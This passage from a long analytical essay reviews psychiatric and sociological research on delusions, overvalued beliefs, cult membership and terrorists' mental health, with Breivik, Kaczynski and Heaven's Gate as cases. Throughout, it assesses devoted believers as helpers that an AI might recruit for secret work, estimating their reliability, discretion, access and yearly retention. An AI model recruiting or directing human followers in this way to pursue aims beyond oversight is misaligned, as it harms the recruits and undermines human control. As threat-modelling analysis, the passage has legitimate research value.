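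Whichever diagnosis is right, Breivik prepared an attack over a long period, kept it secret and carried it out. If Melle is right, a person with schizophrenia can sometimes have the ability, steadiness and discretion that the illness often takes away. If the court was right, the case shows only what a non-psychotic extremist can do. Either way, Breivik chose the mission himself, so the case does not show that anyone else could have directed him.

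### What 109 forensic psychiatrists agreed on

The disagreement over Breivik raised the question of whether psychiatrists can apply the new term consistently. To find out, Rahman, Hartz and colleagues wrote 12 short fictional cases of criminal behaviour, four each for delusion, obsession and extreme overvalued belief. At a professional meeting in Texas in 2018, they showed the cases in random order to 109 forensic psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had definitions of the three terms and chose the one that best described the motive in each case.

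The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.99 for delusion, 0.98 for obsession and 0.91 for extreme overvalued belief (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 0.98). If raters would agree a third of the time by guessing, a kappa of 0.91 means they agreed in about 94 percent of comparisons.

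These figures probably overstate how well psychiatrists would agree about real defendants, because the researchers deliberately wrote easy cases. The people with delusions also heard voices or spoke incoherently, those with obsessions had unwanted intrusive images, and those with extreme overvalued beliefs held beliefs that others clearly shared. A psychiatrist could therefore have sorted most of the cases by looking for other symptoms, without making a difficult judgement about the belief.

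Participants agreed less on one harder case, a group's religious belief about souls travelling to Jupiter. Rahman and colleagues suggest that some participants had overlooked a change in DSM-5, which gives bizarre content less diagnostic weight than earlier editions did. The result also suggests that psychiatrists agree less when a shared belief sounds bizarre, which is often when a court would want the term.

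Participants also could not answer that a belief was normal, or that a person had both a delusion and an extreme overvalued belief. Only the definition of extreme overvalued belief mentioned violence, which may have steered participants towards that answer in criminal cases. High agreement does not show that a category is correct, since people can agree on how to apply a poor definition. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the results preliminary.

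### Pierre's objections and the reply

The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre criticised the proposal in the same issue of the journal, in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* (2020). He notes that none of the 12 cases involved delusional disorder, where a delusion may be the only symptom, or a delusion that two people shared. In older studies of how well raters agreed about delusions, kappa averaged 0.69 and varied widely. Those studies set a different task, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the easy cases helped, but the older average is a more realistic guide to what to expect.

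His broader objection is that extreme overvalued beliefs overlap with shared delusions. People who believe in "gang stalking" think that organised groups are watching, harassing and controlling them. Taken one at a time, these beliefs look like textbook paranoid delusions. But people who hold them can now find each other online, however far apart they live, in communities that confirm the beliefs and reject the diagnosis. If sharing a belief ruled out delusion, a patient would stop being deluded by joining one of these communities.

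Pierre also argues that a delusion can occur within a belief system that others share. Many right-wing extremists shared Breivik's hostility to immigration, but there was no evidence that anyone else shared his belief that he would rule Norway. Pierre suggests paying more attention to whether a belief is grandiose and about the believer. A man who says God speaks to humans can easily find people who agree, but he will have much more trouble if he says God has made him the Messiah.

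Pierre also objects that the word "extreme" describes behaviour, not belief. In the fictional cases, people with extreme overvalued beliefs were no more certain than people with delusions. They counted as extreme because of their crimes. A category that depends on violence can't explain why one believer turns violent while another with the same belief does not. Pierre would instead measure how convinced and preoccupied a person is, and draw on research into conspiracy theories, group dynamics and sacred values.

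Pierre also suspects that the concept of extreme overvalued belief is biased towards the prosecution. If such a belief is not a symptom of anything, he sees little reason to put it in a glossary of psychiatric symptoms, except to stop defendants from using it in an insanity defence. He believes public anger drove the second evaluation of Breivik, because many Norwegians wrongly thought an insanity verdict would let him go free. He also quotes *At a Loss for Words*, a commentary on the 2016 paper. The commentary praised the concept for making it harder for defendants to "exploit untidy areas of our system of classification".

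Rahman, Meloy and Bauer had answered an earlier version of these criticisms in 2019. They argued mainly that courts have to make yes-or-no decisions, so a scale of conviction is of limited help to a jury. If a defence expert calls a belief a delusion and psychiatry has no other word for it, the opposing expert can only argue that it isn't one. They want jurors to have two definitions to choose from. They also think the distinction is useful before any crime takes place, since people who assess threats need to know whether a dangerous preoccupation comes from a delusion, an obsession or a shared belief.

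In the 2020 study, Rahman, Hartz and colleagues concede much of the rest. They accept that it was the crimes in their cases that were extreme, that their work does not explain why only some believers offend, and that a person with schizophrenia can have delusions and extreme overvalued beliefs at once. The 2019 paper gives Pierre some support on bias, since it presents the term partly as a way to rebut claims of delusion. But that motive doesn't make the distinction false, and who benefits in court doesn't affect what a believer is able to do. The overlap with shared delusions matters much more when judging potential helpers, because it means that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee that someone is mentally healthy.

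### How research fields divide the subject

Kristinsdottir and colleagues looked for signs of this confusion in the research literature. They searched a large academic database for terms such as "overvalued idea", "delusion-like belief", "extremist belief" and "radical idea", and kept 4,968 documents published between 2005 and September 2025. They then used software to map which keywords appeared together.

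Publications in psychiatry, psychology and neuroscience clustered around words such as depression, schizophrenia and personality. The main keywords in law, sociology and related fields included politics, the radical right and terrorism. Searches for extreme overvalued beliefs and ideas found 165 studies, while searches for radical beliefs and ideas found 3,073. Kristinsdottir and colleagues conclude that the lack of agreed terms makes it almost impossible to estimate how common overvalued beliefs are or how much violence they cause.

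Keyword counts are weak evidence of disagreement because they show what researchers write about, not whether they would classify the same person differently. Broad search terms such as "radical idea" also return many papers about ordinary politics. Still, the division between the two literatures helps explain why people arguing about AI and its followers so often misunderstand each other, since the psychiatric literature is mostly about patients and the terrorism literature is mostly about organised and capable extremists.

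### A private belief with calm reasoning behind it

Some of the hardest cases involve a belief that nobody else holds. Wernicke described a 40-year-old science teacher, keen and intense about her work, whose male colleague could see into her classroom through a window. She took this as a sign that he was interested in her and became convinced of it. Chance meetings seemed to confirm the belief. After a disturbance involving her supervisor, she entered a psychiatric hospital, whose director declared her incurably insane. Wernicke found nothing odd in how she behaved or spoke, and she recovered once the colleague left on a long journey overseas. Wernicke classified her belief as an overvalued idea, but an American psychiatrist today might diagnose delusional disorder.

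A peer reviewer of Rahman's 2018 paper raised the same problem by asking whether an extreme overvalued belief that nobody shares is simply a delusion. In response, Rahman added a passage suggesting that the simplest test is to look for other evidence of a psychotic disorder. By that test, the teacher was not deluded. But people with delusional disorder have few other symptoms by definition, so most of them would not count as deluded either. Rahman accepts something close to this and suggests that some people with that diagnosis may have overvalued ideas rather than delusions.

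Describing a belief broadly enough can also make it seem shared. Rahman, Meloy and Bauer do this with John Hinckley, who tried to assassinate President Ronald Reagan in the hope of winning the actress Jodie Foster's love. They argue that his attitude was shared because many people feel passionately about celebrities. But few of Foster's admirers thought that shooting a president would win her love. Described that broadly, almost any delusion is shared. For example, a man with the delusion that his wife is having affairs also lives among people who value fidelity.

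New ideas in science and religion also begin with one person, so a belief isn't a delusion just because nobody else holds it yet. It matters more whether the person can follow an objection and change their mind. Even if they can't, they may still be a capable worker, as the teacher was before the dispute.

### When a well person takes over a delusion

Since the late nineteenth century, psychiatrists have used the term *folie à deux* ("madness of two") for cases in which one person passes a delusion on to another, who is usually more passive or subordinate. DSM-IV called this shared psychotic disorder. To receive the diagnosis, the second person had to be in a close relationship with someone who already had a delusion, and had to have no other psychotic disorder. DSM-5 dropped the separate diagnosis.

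Pierre points out a contradiction in the old category. The usual treatment was to separate the two people, which suggests that the person who took over the belief was more impressionable than ill. But in published cases these people often have other psychiatric problems, and many received medication, though it is unclear whether they needed it. Psychiatrists have also reported cases involving three or four people and whole families, and some have asked whether a cult could be a very large example. Nobody has established how many people must accept a belief before it counts as part of a culture.

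In these cases, two people can hold the same belief but differ greatly in what they can do. The person who is ill may be disorganised and unable to work, while the other keeps a job and runs the household. The healthier partner is therefore potentially a much more useful helper, but may not stay committed. If their conviction depends on daily contact with one person, it may fade when that contact ends.

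### When a devoted member falls ill

A person can also start as a healthy believer and become psychotic later. Wernicke's example was Raskolnikov, the former student in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who decides that exceptional people may break the law and murders a pawnbroker. Afterwards he becomes feverish and imagines that people are following him and talking about him. Wernicke thought that the murder came from an overvalued idea, and that delusions followed because Raskolnikov couldn't reconcile the killing with his view of himself as compassionate. Because the example is fictional, it illustrates the sequence but can't show how often it happens.

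Outside fiction, the change might be hard to notice at first. Suppose a member of a strict religious movement develops mania. He still recites the movement's doctrine, so his beliefs may look the same to an outsider. Other members can more easily see that something is wrong, because he now claims to be the prophet himself, hardly sleeps and speaks too fast to follow. His devotion may be stronger than ever, but he can no longer manage the group's money or keep its secrets.

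### Whether agreement from a chatbot counts as sharing

A user might develop a belief that only a chatbot supports. DSM-5 describes culture as systems of knowledge, rules and practices that people learn and pass on across generations. Rahman and colleagues would also count beliefs that spread online as cultural, but one user and one chatbot hardly form a culture by either definition. The old diagnosis of shared psychotic disorder doesn't fit well either, since it required another person with a delusion.

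Sharing a belief with others counts against a diagnosis of delusion. One reason, as Scott Alexander noted, is that healthy people pick up odd ideas from those around them, so a shared belief has an ordinary explanation. Other people can also object, so a belief that lasts among them has passed at least some outside check. A chatbot's agreement should not count as sharing if it only repeats the user's theory in more confident language, because the user didn't get the belief from the chatbot and the chatbot didn't test it.

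The answer is less clear if the chatbot introduced the idea. The user may have learned it much as they would from a misleading book, and a user who drops it when shown better evidence is misinformed but not deluded. If the chatbot gives many users the same idea, they may later find each other and form a community. Others would then share the belief in the ordinary sense, though communities can also form around beliefs that began as delusions, as the gang-stalking groups did.

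Pierre's point about beliefs that concern the believer also applies here. Strangers can easily share the belief that a chatbot is conscious, but the belief that it has chosen one particular user to save the world is much harder to share unless others accept that user as a leader.

### Sharing and functioning as separate axes

These cases are easier to sort if one asks separately whether others share the belief and whether the person can still manage everyday life, which gives four possible combinations.

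| | Everyday functioning intact | Everyday functioning impaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Others share the belief** | A devoted member of a movement who keeps a job | A person with anorexia, or a devoted member in a manic episode |
| **Nobody else shares the belief** | An employed person with delusional disorder | A person with schizophrenia who has a private delusion and cannot work |

People can be impaired by a belief even when others share it, as in anorexia. Many people think being thin is desirable, and British psychiatrists treat the patient's much stronger version of this belief as an overvalued idea rather than a delusion. The patient may still starve to death. According to Rahman, Meloy and Bauer, people who assess threats of violence call a fixation on a political or personal cause pathological only when the person's work or relationships deteriorate. Someone with an extreme overvalued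 belief can therefore be seriously impaired, whereas ideological devotion, as defined at the start, leaves everyday abilities intact.

Functioning affects usefulness more directly than the other axis does, whether or not a psychiatrist would call the belief a delusion. The data-centre engineer's colleagues would notice missed deadlines and strange behaviour long before they learned what the engineer believed.

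Whether others share the belief still matters, but less directly. Fellow believers can reassure someone who has doubts, take over when a member falls ill and divide up the work. They can also notice a problem and report it, or quarrel over doctrine. A solitary believer lacks this support, but fewer people could give the plan away.

Both axes are matters of degree. A belief may have one other supporter or a million. A person may function well at work but badly at home, and either can change within months, so a single interview or an employment record can't show whether someone will function well for as long as a task lasts.

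## How often members of cults and extremist groups are mentally ill

If firm conviction and psychosis are separate, people in movements with unusual doctrines should often hold strange beliefs without being ill. Psychiatrists and psychologists have tested members of such movements since the 1960s, and other researchers have counted diagnoses among terrorists. Their results vary widely, mainly because they studied very different samples.

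### Strange beliefs with little distress

In 1999, the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and her colleagues gave a delusion inventory to Druids and Hare Krishnas, to Christians, to non-religious people, and to psychiatric inpatients with delusions. The inventory covers experiences that resemble delusions, such as feeling persecuted or feeling that one has a special destiny. For each experience they report, people rate how much it distresses them, how often they think about it and how firmly they believe it.

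The Druids and Hare Krishnas reported more of these beliefs than the Christians or the non-religious people did. They did not differ significantly from the patients in the number of beliefs or in how firmly they held them, but they were significantly less distressed and preoccupied.

Pierre proposed measuring how convinced and how preoccupied a believer is. In this comparison, only preoccupation separated members from patients. Preoccupation also matters more for usefulness, because a person who can't stop thinking about a belief has less attention left for a task. But the inventory doesn't measure whether someone can hold a job or keep a secret. Some of its items also overlap with religious teaching, so a devotee may agree with them because the movement teaches them.

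### Why clinical studies of members disagree

The best-known study that found little mental illness is *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), by Ungerleider and Wellisch. They interviewed and tested 50 current and former members of various groups and found no evidence of "insanity or mental illness in the legal sense". All 50 had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, in which someone tries to argue a member out of a group, often while holding the member against their will.

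That is a narrow finding, since a person can have a serious disorder without being legally insane. Feldmann and Johnson's *Cult Membership as a Source of Self-Cohesion* omits this qualification and reports that the 1979 study found no mental illness. The study's 33 current members also had a strong motive to look healthy, because the researchers had promised to give their results to a court if necessary. They scored higher than the former members on a personality-test scale that detects attempts to make a good impression. The 1979 study also contradicts itself about which group had the raised scores for paranoia and schizophrenia.

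*Clinical profiles of Hare Krishna devotees*, a 1983 study by Ross, has a better sample because he tested all 42 devotees at a temple in Melbourne. Every score was in the normal range, as were the results of psychiatric interviews with six randomly chosen devotees. Mental health was slightly worse after a year and a half in the movement and slightly better after three years. Devotees may have adjusted by then, or the unhappy ones may have left.

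Feldmann and Johnson also write that other studies found "substantial numbers of severely disturbed individuals" in certain cults, most of them with schizophrenia or mania. Their only citation is a 1964 paper by Kiev and Francis on psychiatric illness in Subud, a spiritual movement that began in Indonesia, which is weak support for a claim about cults in general. Another often-cited report of disturbance, by Spero in 1982, describes 65 cult members he was treating in psychotherapy, so all of them had already come for help.

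The results of studies of former members depend heavily on who is sampled. Galanter (1983) surveyed former members of the Unification Church, a movement Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea. They had left an average of 3.8 years earlier. Lewis and Bromley (1987) asked people who had left various groups about seven symptoms, including nightmares, amnesia and hallucinations or delusions. Martin and colleagues (1992) tested clients at Wellspring, an American treatment centre for former cult members.

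| Former members | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left the Unification Church (Galanter) | 66 | 36% said serious emotional problems had emerged after they left |
| Left without any counselling (Lewis and Bromley) | 89 | 27% reported at least one of seven symptoms |
| Left after voluntary counselling (Lewis and Bromley) | 29 | 76% reported at least one |
| Left after forced deprogramming (Lewis and Bromley) | 36 | 89% reported at least one |
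| Clients at Wellspring (Martin and colleagues) | 111 | 95% had a clinically significant score on at least one scale |

The most informative comparison is within Lewis and Bromley's survey, because everyone in it was asked about the same symptoms, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. Deprogramming may be traumatic, counsellors may encourage people to see themselves as damaged, or families may seek help mainly for members who are already unwell. In any of these cases, a researcher who finds former members through counsellors will see far more distress than one who finds people who left on their own.

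Aronoff and Lynn (1996) tested whether former members exaggerate their problems to discredit the group, as some critics suggest. They asked 58 students to answer as if they were former members in treatment. On most measures, the students scored more extremely than 45 real clients. The real clients were also more depressed than 56 students who answered normally. This is evidence against simple faking, but it doesn't rule out milder exaggeration.

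Even the distressed samples mostly show anxiety, depression and dependence rather than psychosis. Lewis and Bromley found hallucinations or delusions in 15.6 percent of former members, and an earlier survey of 400 people by Conway and Siegelman found them in 14 percent. Neither study examined participants clinically or compared them with people who never joined a cult. Many former members recover fairly quickly. When Wright (1991) interviewed 45 people who had left three movements voluntarily, 40 percent reported some difficulty in the first year, but 89 percent had returned to ordinary life within two years.

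Samples of current members probably understate mental illness. In a study of occult sects in southern England, a researcher approached 70 groups. Nineteen agreed to take part, but only nine supplied data, and only from some of their members. Leaders who allow testing may also put forward their healthiest followers. Doctrine can hide illness too. Members of the Swedish movement Word of Life believed that saying they felt sick would make the sickness worse, so a depressed member had a religious reason not to report depression on a questionnaire.

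In a Swedish study of 43 people who had left Word of Life, 26 percent had received care in a psychiatric clinic or hospital since leaving, compared with 2 percent before joining. They may have been ill while they were members, or become ill after losing their friends and beliefs at the same time. The studies therefore support only the conclusion that most current members of the movements tested show no obvious psychiatric illness. They don't establish that cults are good for people or that members are as healthy as they appear.

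### How few people join and how many leave

The Unification Church was at the centre of the public argument about "brainwashing" in the 1970s and 1980s. *A critique of brainwashing claims* (Richardson) describes the idea as an explanation that appealed to people who could not accept that young adults had freely rejected their families' values. *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) notes that a disproportionate share of conversion research deals with this claim. If the Church's methods had overpowered people's judgement, most people who attended its workshops should have joined.

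Very few of the people the Unification Church approached became members. Galanter followed 104 people who attended the Church's workshops in the United States, and nine joined. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. She reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about nine in ten did not join, and that most who joined left within two years. Both studies included only people interested enough to attend a workshop, so the share of everyone approached who joined must have been much smaller.

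Galanter found that those who joined were people who quickly formed stronger ties inside the group than they had outside it and felt that its creed gave them a purpose. In interviews, Levine and Salter asked 106 members of nine movements why they had joined. Feelings such as loneliness, rejection or sadness were mentioned by 43 percent, and a personal or family crisis by 34 percent. *Joining and leaving a new religious movement* (2008), which compares 20 former members with current members and outsiders, suggests that membership made up for something missing earlier in people's lives. After converting, people may remember their old lives as worse than they were, but the troubles they describe are common and do not amount to psychosis.

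Other groups also have high turnover. Newcombe, in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups*, calls voluntary departure from extremist groups "both frequent and normal", even when new recruits keep the total membership constant. *Twist how beliefs may come and go*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists reasons members find it hard to leave. Over time they may acquire a spouse, children and a home within the group and lose touch with friends and family outside it. *Cult membership* (2017), based on interviews with 31 former members, compares membership to addiction because people persist despite the damage it does them.

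Barker's result allows a rough estimate of how likely a new member is to stay for a year. If half of new members leave within two years at a constant rate, the chance is about 71 percent (the square root of 0.5), compared with 7 percent for the helper in the earlier example, who had a 5 percent weekly risk of failure. But a person can stay in a church while doing very little for it, so 71 percent is an upper limit on how many would complete a year of demanding secret work. Departures probably cluster early, so a recruiter who waited a year or two before trusting anyone would have a smaller but steadier group to choose from.

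### Mental illness among lone and group terrorists

Terrorist groups demand more of their members than most religious movements do, because members have to carry out dangerous tasks and avoid the police. Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015) compared 119 lone attackers with a matched sample of terrorists who belonged to groups. They recorded a history of mental illness for 31.9 percent of the lone attackers and 3.4 percent of the group members, so the odds were about 13.5 times as high among the lone attackers.

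These figures cover all kinds of mental illness. For psychosis in particular, *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites rates of 8 percent for schizophrenia and 2 percent for delusional disorder among lone attackers. Both rates are higher than among group members or in the general population, where an estimated 0.2 percent of people have delusional disorder. Still, at least 90 percent of lone attackers had neither diagnosis.

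Several reviews have since combined the available studies.

| Review | Conditions counted | Rate among terrorists or radicalised people |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | Mental health problems of any kind | 0% to 57% across samples; 14.4% for confirmed diagnoses, pooled |
| Trimbur and colleagues | Psychiatric disorders | 3.4% to 48.5% across samples |
| Sarma and colleagues | Diagnosed disorders over a lifetime | 17%, or 26% with suspected disorders |
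| Catapano and colleagues | Psychotic disorders only | 7.4% to 54.5% across samples |

The first row comes from *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism*, whose pooled figure covers 1,705 people in 19 samples. *Youth mental health and religiously framed radicalization in the Middle East* summarises the review by Trimbur and colleagues, which also found higher rates among lone attackers. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* gives the results of *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a meta-analysis by Sarma, Carthy and Cox.

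A pooled rate of 14 to 17 percent is unremarkable. An American survey from the early 1990s found that 17 percent of the general population had experienced major depression at some point, not counting other disorders. The comparison is rough because surveys detect more illness than medical records do, but it gives no reason to think most terrorists are mentally ill. These reviews also contradict the older view that terrorists are mentally healthier than other people.

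The newest of the four reviews, *Is There a Relationship between Psychotic Disorders and the Radicalization Process?* (Catapano, Cipolla and colleagues, 2024), covered ten studies of 128 people in total, of whom 41 had a psychotic disorder. Among those 41, 29 had schizophrenia and three had delusional disorder. Thirty-two of the 41 were mass shooters, five were lone terrorists and two belonged to terrorist groups. The studies did not specify the setting in which the other two acted.

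This does not show that a third of radicalised people are psychotic, because Catapano and colleagues counted anyone involved in a mass shooting as radicalised, although many such killers have no political cause. They also included case reports, which clinicians had written because the person was psychotic. The highest rate, 54.5 percent, comes from research on mass shooters, and the lowest from a sample of 27 radicalised people, two of whom had a disorder. One study with a useful comparison group found that 13.3 percent of radicalised offenders and 13 percent of other offenders had ever had a psychotic episode.

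The way researchers obtain diagnoses adds to the uncertainty. Many rely on press reports, and journalists may look much harder for signs of illness in a lone attacker than in the twentieth member of a known organisation. If researchers assume that people are healthy when the press doesn't mention illness, they will underestimate illness among group members. Police and court records are better sources, but where studies in the review by Gill and colleagues had access to them, the rate of diagnosis rose only to about 17 percent. This suggests that open sources don't miss a great many diagnoses overall, though they may still miss more among group members than among lone attackers.

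Ten of the 41 psychotic people in Catapano and colleagues' review had killed themselves or been killed by police, so clinicians diagnosed them after death from records and other people's recollections. Clinicians who know that someone committed a massacre may read illness into that person's earlier behaviour. But interviewing only survivors leaves out attackers who planned to die, and they may differ from those who hoped to escape. Prison can also cause illness that was absent at the time of the crime. A study of young people jailed for ISIS-related offences in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq found depression in 89.8 percent and post-traumatic stress disorder in 69.5 percent, which may reflect war and imprisonment more than anything that led them to join.

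### Why groups reject unstable recruits

The most likely explanation for the difference between lone and group attackers is that groups turn away people who seem unstable. Catapano and colleagues suggest that groups may regard people with mental disorders as unreliable and hard to train or coordinate. Secret organisations have particular reason to care about reliability, because each member knows some of the others, and one who talks too freely, attracts the police or misses a meeting can expose the rest.

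Some recruiters have stated such preferences explicitly. British police found a training manual in Manchester in 2000 that American prosecutors attributed to al-Qaeda. The qualities it lists for members include commitment to the cause, obedience, patience, calmness, the ability to keep secrets and freedom from illness. These closely match willingness, ability, steadiness and discretion. A committed believer in a psychotic episode would fail several of the manual's other requirements.

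In later work, Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) divided terrorists into more categories than lone and group, and found that mental disorder became less common as attackers worked with more accomplices. This fits the explanation that groups select for stability, since a poor choice of member would do the most harm in groups with the most people to coordinate.

Processes other than screening could also produce this pattern. People with schizophrenia often withdraw from others, and a suspicious person may refuse to join a group that would have accepted him. Groups may also admit people who later become ill and then expel them. Someone whom a group has rejected may attack alone, which would raise the rate of mental illness among lone attackers and lower it among members. All of these processes imply that psychosis is hard to combine with organised secret work, but only deliberate rejection shows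 what recruiters want. Nobody has good records of the people whom terrorist groups turned away.

The evidence therefore shows most clearly how human recruiters judge people for work that depends on trust. Among devoted recruits, they prefer those who are stable. They have less reason to be selective for something like the parcel errand.

### What lone attackers with psychotic disorders managed to plan

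People whom no group would accept can still do serious harm. Corner and Gill found that lone attackers with a mental illness prepared about as methodically as those without one. According to CREST's *Knowledge Management Across the Four Counter-Terrorism ‘Ps’*, short-term stress may be important in moving lone attackers with mental health problems to plan and act. A person can therefore plan an attack while ill.

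Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is the clearest example of long preparation by someone diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, killing three people and injuring 23, while living alone in a cabin in Montana. A court-appointed psychiatrist gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia but found him fit to stand trial. Kaczynski rejected the diagnosis, and others have doubted it. If it was right, a person with schizophrenia kept up a secret campaign for 17 years. He gave himself away by demanding that newspapers publish his manifesto, in which his brother recognised his ideas and style.

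David Copeland, who planned for less time than Breivik, set off three nail bombs in London within two weeks in April 1999. He targeted black, Bangladeshi and gay communities and killed three people. Several psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, but the jury rejected his plea of diminished responsibility and convicted him of murder. As with Breivik, experts disagreed about whether he was psychotic, and their dispute was partly about his orderly planning.

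Such cases come from a biased sample. A person whose plan collapses because he forgets a step, loses interest or tells a neighbour may never appear in a database of attackers, so these databases make psychotic people who consider an attack seem better at planning than they are. Both men also worked alone and, like Breivik, chose their own aims, so neither case shows that anyone else could have directed them.

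## What Heaven's Gate and Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Unlike Breivik and Kaczynski, the members of Heaven's Gate and Aum Shinrikyo pursued aims that a leader set, so they are more like the helpers an AI might recruit. Heaven's Gate was an American group whose members expected a spacecraft to take them to a higher level of existence, and 39 of them killed themselves together in 1997. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leading members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both groups included educated people who worked steadily for years, but Aum's history suggests that devotion can make capable people worse at their work.

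### How Heaven's Gate began and who stayed

Marshall Applewhite, a music professor who had lost his university post in 1970, met the nurse Bonnie Nettles in Houston in 1972. They came to believe that they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation. According to *Heaven's Gate Timeline*, a scholarly profile by the World Religions and Spirituality Project, both went to prison after they failed to return a hired car and Nettles committed credit card fraud. Applewhite seems to have worked out much of his teaching during his six months in prison.

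The pair taught that opponents would kill them, that they would come back to life a few days later, and that a spacecraft would carry them and their followers to the "Next Level", which they described as a physical place. The Seattle Times' *Cult's Leader Preached Metamorphosis In Space* (1997) reported that many of these themes appeared on the group's website two decades later.

In the mid-1970s the two leaders of Heaven's Gate held 130 public meetings in the United States and Canada. About 200 people came to one in Waldport, Oregon, in September 1975, and 33 of them (roughly one in six) joined. That is a higher share than joined the Unification Church after its workshops, but many recruits soon left. Later that year the leaders withdrew from public view, divided their followers into small cells and banned sex, newspapers, television and friendships, and about half the group left. Lalich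 (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, instead dates a loss of half or more to 1976, when the leaders gathered everyone at a camp in Wyoming and imposed stricter rules.

Heaven's Gate had around 200 members at its peak. Only 38 followers, less than a fifth of that peak, died with Applewhite. Not all of them were early recruits, since the youngest was 26 and had been a small child in 1975.

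### What members of Heaven's Gate could do

The greatest strength of Heaven's Gate was how much its members were willing to do for it. They gave up their families, careers and names, and a few of the men, including Applewhite, had themselves castrated to control sexual desire. In 1975 the leaders asked followers whether they would bear arms for the cause. The group later owned a few guns but never used them, and its members harmed nobody outside the group. Their suicides therefore don't show whether they would have attacked other people if Applewhite had asked.

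Heaven's Gate members were also capable. Many early recruits had some university education, and most of those who stayed to the end were well educated. Members earned money from technical writing, computing and car repairs, and in the group's last years they designed websites for customers under the name Higher Source. This work required them to understand what a client wanted and finish the job, which would be difficult for a group of people with disorganised thinking. It was still ordinary, small-scale commercial work, and it may not have been the group's only source of money. Some people attribute the improvement in its finances in 1976 to a $300,000 inheritance.

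Some Heaven's Gate members stayed for more than 20 years. If 200 people had belonged in 1976 and 38 of them had remained in 1997, with departures at a constant rate, about 92 percent would have stayed through any given year. The comparable figure for the helper with a 1 percent chance of failing each week was 59 percent. The 92 percent overstates how many early recruits stayed, because some of the 38 joined later. But many departures came early, so members who remained after the first years were probably more likely to stay through a given year than the average suggests.

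A strict routine helped keep Heaven's Gate together. Lalich reports that at one stage members had to go to a central post every twelve minutes to see whether a leader needed anything. The group had rules for the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush, and members discussed one another's lapses in "slippage meetings". Each member also reported daily to a "check partner" on whether their behaviour differed from the leaders'. People who can keep to such rules for years could probably keep to a dull, repetitive task.

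The group's discretion is harder to judge. It avoided publicity from 1976 until the early 1990s, and few scholars or members of the public had heard of it, but it had no serious crime to hide and hardly anyone was looking for it. When its plans became dangerous to its own members, it announced them, saying much more than a group trying to conceal a plan would have. It warned on a poster in 1994 that members might have to shed their "borrowed human bodies", and suggested in a notice on its website in 1996 that this might be its last contact with humanity. In February 1997 members wrote online that the Hale-Bopp comet was the sign they had been waiting for, but nobody intervened.

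The group's weakest point was access, largely because the discipline that made members steady also required them to leave their homes and jobs and cut their ties with the outside world. The data-centre engineer in the earlier example would have lost the job that made them useful by joining. Higher Source gave members contact with customers, but the group had no evident influence over institutions.

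*The Modus Operandi of Modern Religious Movements* describes the Heaven's Gate deaths in March 1997 as methodical and planned in every detail. During the last week, members asked for no visitors and recorded farewell messages, which reached Rio DiAngelo, a member who had just left. Two followers who were absent later killed themselves as well. The members could coordinate under extreme conditions, but an AI that relied on them would have lost nearly all its helpers at once.

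### Bounded choice

The sociologist Janja Lalich wanted to explain how people who were neither stupid nor obviously ill could agree to such a plan. She interviewed former members, sympathisers and relatives, and studied the group's writings and recordings. Her theory of "bounded choice" draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of what they know and can consider. In her account, a group can narrow those limits until a disastrous decision looks like the sensible one.

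Four things together produce this effect. Followers have a strong emotional bond with a leader and accept a doctrine that explains everything and prescribes a route to salvation. Open rules govern their behaviour. Less visibly, members copy and watch one another, and learn which questions not to ask. Lalich calls the result a "self-sealing system", because members interpret whatever happens as support for the doctrine. The most committed eventually can't imagine a life outside. They still make choices, but only among the options that the group's beliefs allow.

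One member's farewell statement shows the reasoning:

1. The writer trusted Applewhite and Nettles completely and depended on them for a connection with the Next Level.
2. Applewhite was leaving to join Nettles, who had died of cancer in 1985.
3. Anyone who stayed behind would put that connection at risk.
4. So the writer should leave with him.

The conclusion follows fairly well from the first three steps. The mistake is in the beliefs about the leaders and the Next Level, which everyone the writer lived with accepted. These beliefs fit the forensic description of an extreme overvalued belief better than that of a private delusion, and holding them required no thought disorder.

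Members of Heaven's Gate also changed their beliefs when their leaders revised the doctrine. Early members expected their living bodies to be transformed before they boarded the spacecraft. After Nettles died, Applewhite told followers that she had abandoned her body to reach the Next Level and would wait for them there. Members later described their bodies as "vehicles" they could leave behind. The early teaching did not include suicide, but by 1997 members regarded it as a way to reach the Next Level.

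In Heaven's Gate, one man could revise the doctrine and dozens of people would act on the new version. This is an important difference from clinical delusion, in which a patient's beliefs can change but a doctor or friend usually can't direct the changes. Lalich describes the fully committed member as "a deployable agent for the group or leader", which is close to what an AI would need in a reliable helper.

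Bounded choice is less convincing as an account of the group as a whole. Most people who joined later left, including DiAngelo, who left in the final week, saying he had work to do elsewhere for the Next Level. Lalich can answer that people who leave have not reached the final stage of commitment, but if leaving is the only sign of this, the theory can't predict who will stay. It would be stronger if researchers could measure members' commitment before seeing who left. Lalich also developed the theory from only two groups, Heaven's Gate and the Democratic Workers Party, a left-wing political organisation.

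The World Religions and Spirituality Project takes the fact that so many members left as evidence against "brainwashing" and finds no evidence that Applewhite's followers were mentally ill or unusually credulous. That falls short of a clinical finding that they were healthy, but their years of paid work and close cooperation make it very unlikely that most of them were psychotic.

### How Aum Shinrikyo grew and hid its crimes

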